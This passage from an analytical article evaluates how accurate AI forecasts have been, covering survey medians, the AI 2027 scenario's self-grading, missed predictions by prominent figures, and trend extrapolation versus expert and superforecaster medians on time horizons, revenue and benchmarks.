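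Survey medians for distant events are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and that changing a question's wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2054 figure is therefore good evidence that AI researchers did not expect a result soon, but it only weakly indicates how many years away they thought it was.

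### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The team presented it as faster than its central forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, team member Scott Alexander suggested treating it as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He wrote that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and others on the team had later medians.

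In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

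The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, so the team averaged within each category first and got 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the team had dropped some older predictions, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping them may account for some of the rise. Todd notes that in the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

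Its political predictions were less accurate. The story had China merging its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the authors do not think AI companies' security is as strong as the story described. Their largest quantitative error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. The story was written as a fast scenario, so events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace suggest that the authors' own, slower expectations were close.

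### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known forecasts were far too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent public predictions. By 15 August 2026 it had settled five and graded four of them as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which the Ledger judged by the number of radiologists.
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
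- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The Ledger's 20% success rate is low partly because it covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Its deadlines are also strict, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction may only be late, since AI was writing more than 75% of Google's production code by autumn 2026, but Musk's was much further off.

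Less famous forecasts have a mixed record. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A post titled *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the 2024 essay of the same name, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

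Forecasts of rapid economic change have also been too fast. Hanania, a political commentator, wrote in November 2026 that people who predicted much better AI had clearly been right, but that this made it more puzzling that growth and job losses had not followed. Most panel forecasters did not expect rapid change. Todd says that he and most others correctly predicted no large effect on output or employment by now. They slightly underestimated AI use, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be roughly right about the economy.

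### Comparing the methods

The time-horizon question allows a direct comparison of methods because everyone started from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and forecast the same quantity for the end of the year. The table also shows what two simple extrapolations would have given.

| Method | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Recent trend, doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours |
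| Public median | 3 hours |
| Expert median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecaster median | 3.5 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |

The expert median matches the long-run trend, so the experts' judgement added nothing to it. Todd's forecast is close to the recent trend. These matches do not show how anyone reached their number. At METR's latest pace, the rough estimate of five and a half hours for November would grow to about seven by the end of December, so the recent trend will probably come closest.

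Revenue shows the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that this revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Growth at the 2024 rate would bring it to $90 billion by the end of 2026, which matches the superforecasters' forecast, while growth at the 2025 rate would bring it to over $120 billion.

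The companies themselves made the lowest forecast, although they had the best information about the business. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for revenue growth of about 2.2-fold in 2026, and Anthropic for fourfold at most. If OpenAI started from $20 billion and Anthropic from $10 billion, those budgets imply combined revenue of at most $84 billion. The actual total passed that before August.

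Extrapolating the recent trend in a benchmark score is less reliable because the forecast depends on where the trend starts. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% in December 2024, and the best score a year later was about 40%. A forecaster who then extrapolated the growth in the odds of a correct answer since the 2% score would have predicted 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. One who started from the 24% score would have predicted 54%.

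In the 2025 survey, some people underestimated Cybench scores because they ignored the trend and thought the test looked hard. On SWE-bench Verified, some overestimated scores, arguing that they usually rise quickly once they start to climb.

In the 2022 tournament, the broadest comparison, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but there is no evidence that even it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so the result may not apply to AI. It also gives no guidance on which past period to extrapolate.

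Some trend forecasts cannot be checked yet. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their combined capability scale by three years and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called this a naive forecast and warned that the causes of the trend could change. Forecasts like this are useful for comparing methods because the researchers published the rule that produced the number.

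### Should forecasters correct for having been too slow?

One could conclude that forecasters are always too slow about AI and that everyone should simply raise their estimates. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because the misses are not independent. The five LEAP questions that Todd scored all depended on the same few companies' models, over about a year. If errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, they tell a forecaster about as much about the typical error as this many independent questions:

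n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the five questions had a correlation of 0.7 with one another, an illustrative figure, they would count as about 1.3 independent questions. The panel's five underestimates would then amount to little more than one surprise, that progress had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.

The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Contest organisers like benchmarks because their results are easy to settle, but benchmarks mostly cover tasks on which scores are about to rise fast. On the questions about robustness, climate technology and public concern, forecasts were too high. Forecasts of household robots and driverless cars have also mostly been too optimistic, but these contests rarely include them.

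Forecasters also learn from past results. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's MATH result as a warning not to underestimate progress, though the group's forecasts were still too low. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating that LEAP's superforecasters gave AI's importance by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts' average. If forecasters have already corrected for past underestimates, a further correction may overshoot.

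The 2025 survey can be used to test such a correction. Suppose a forecaster had learned from the MATH result to double every predicted gain, measured in log-odds. This is a modest correction, since the actual gain on MATH was almost four times the predicted one.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Forecast with the gain doubled | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
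| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 83% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 87% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 58% | 40.7% |

The correction would have turned the worst forecast, for Cybench, into the best, but it would have made the other three worse and raised the average error from 10 points to 12. In April 2026 the same correction would have raised the experts' time-horizon forecast from 3.4 hours to 7.7, which will probably be much closer to the result. A forecaster at the start of either year had no reliable way of knowing whether the correction would help.
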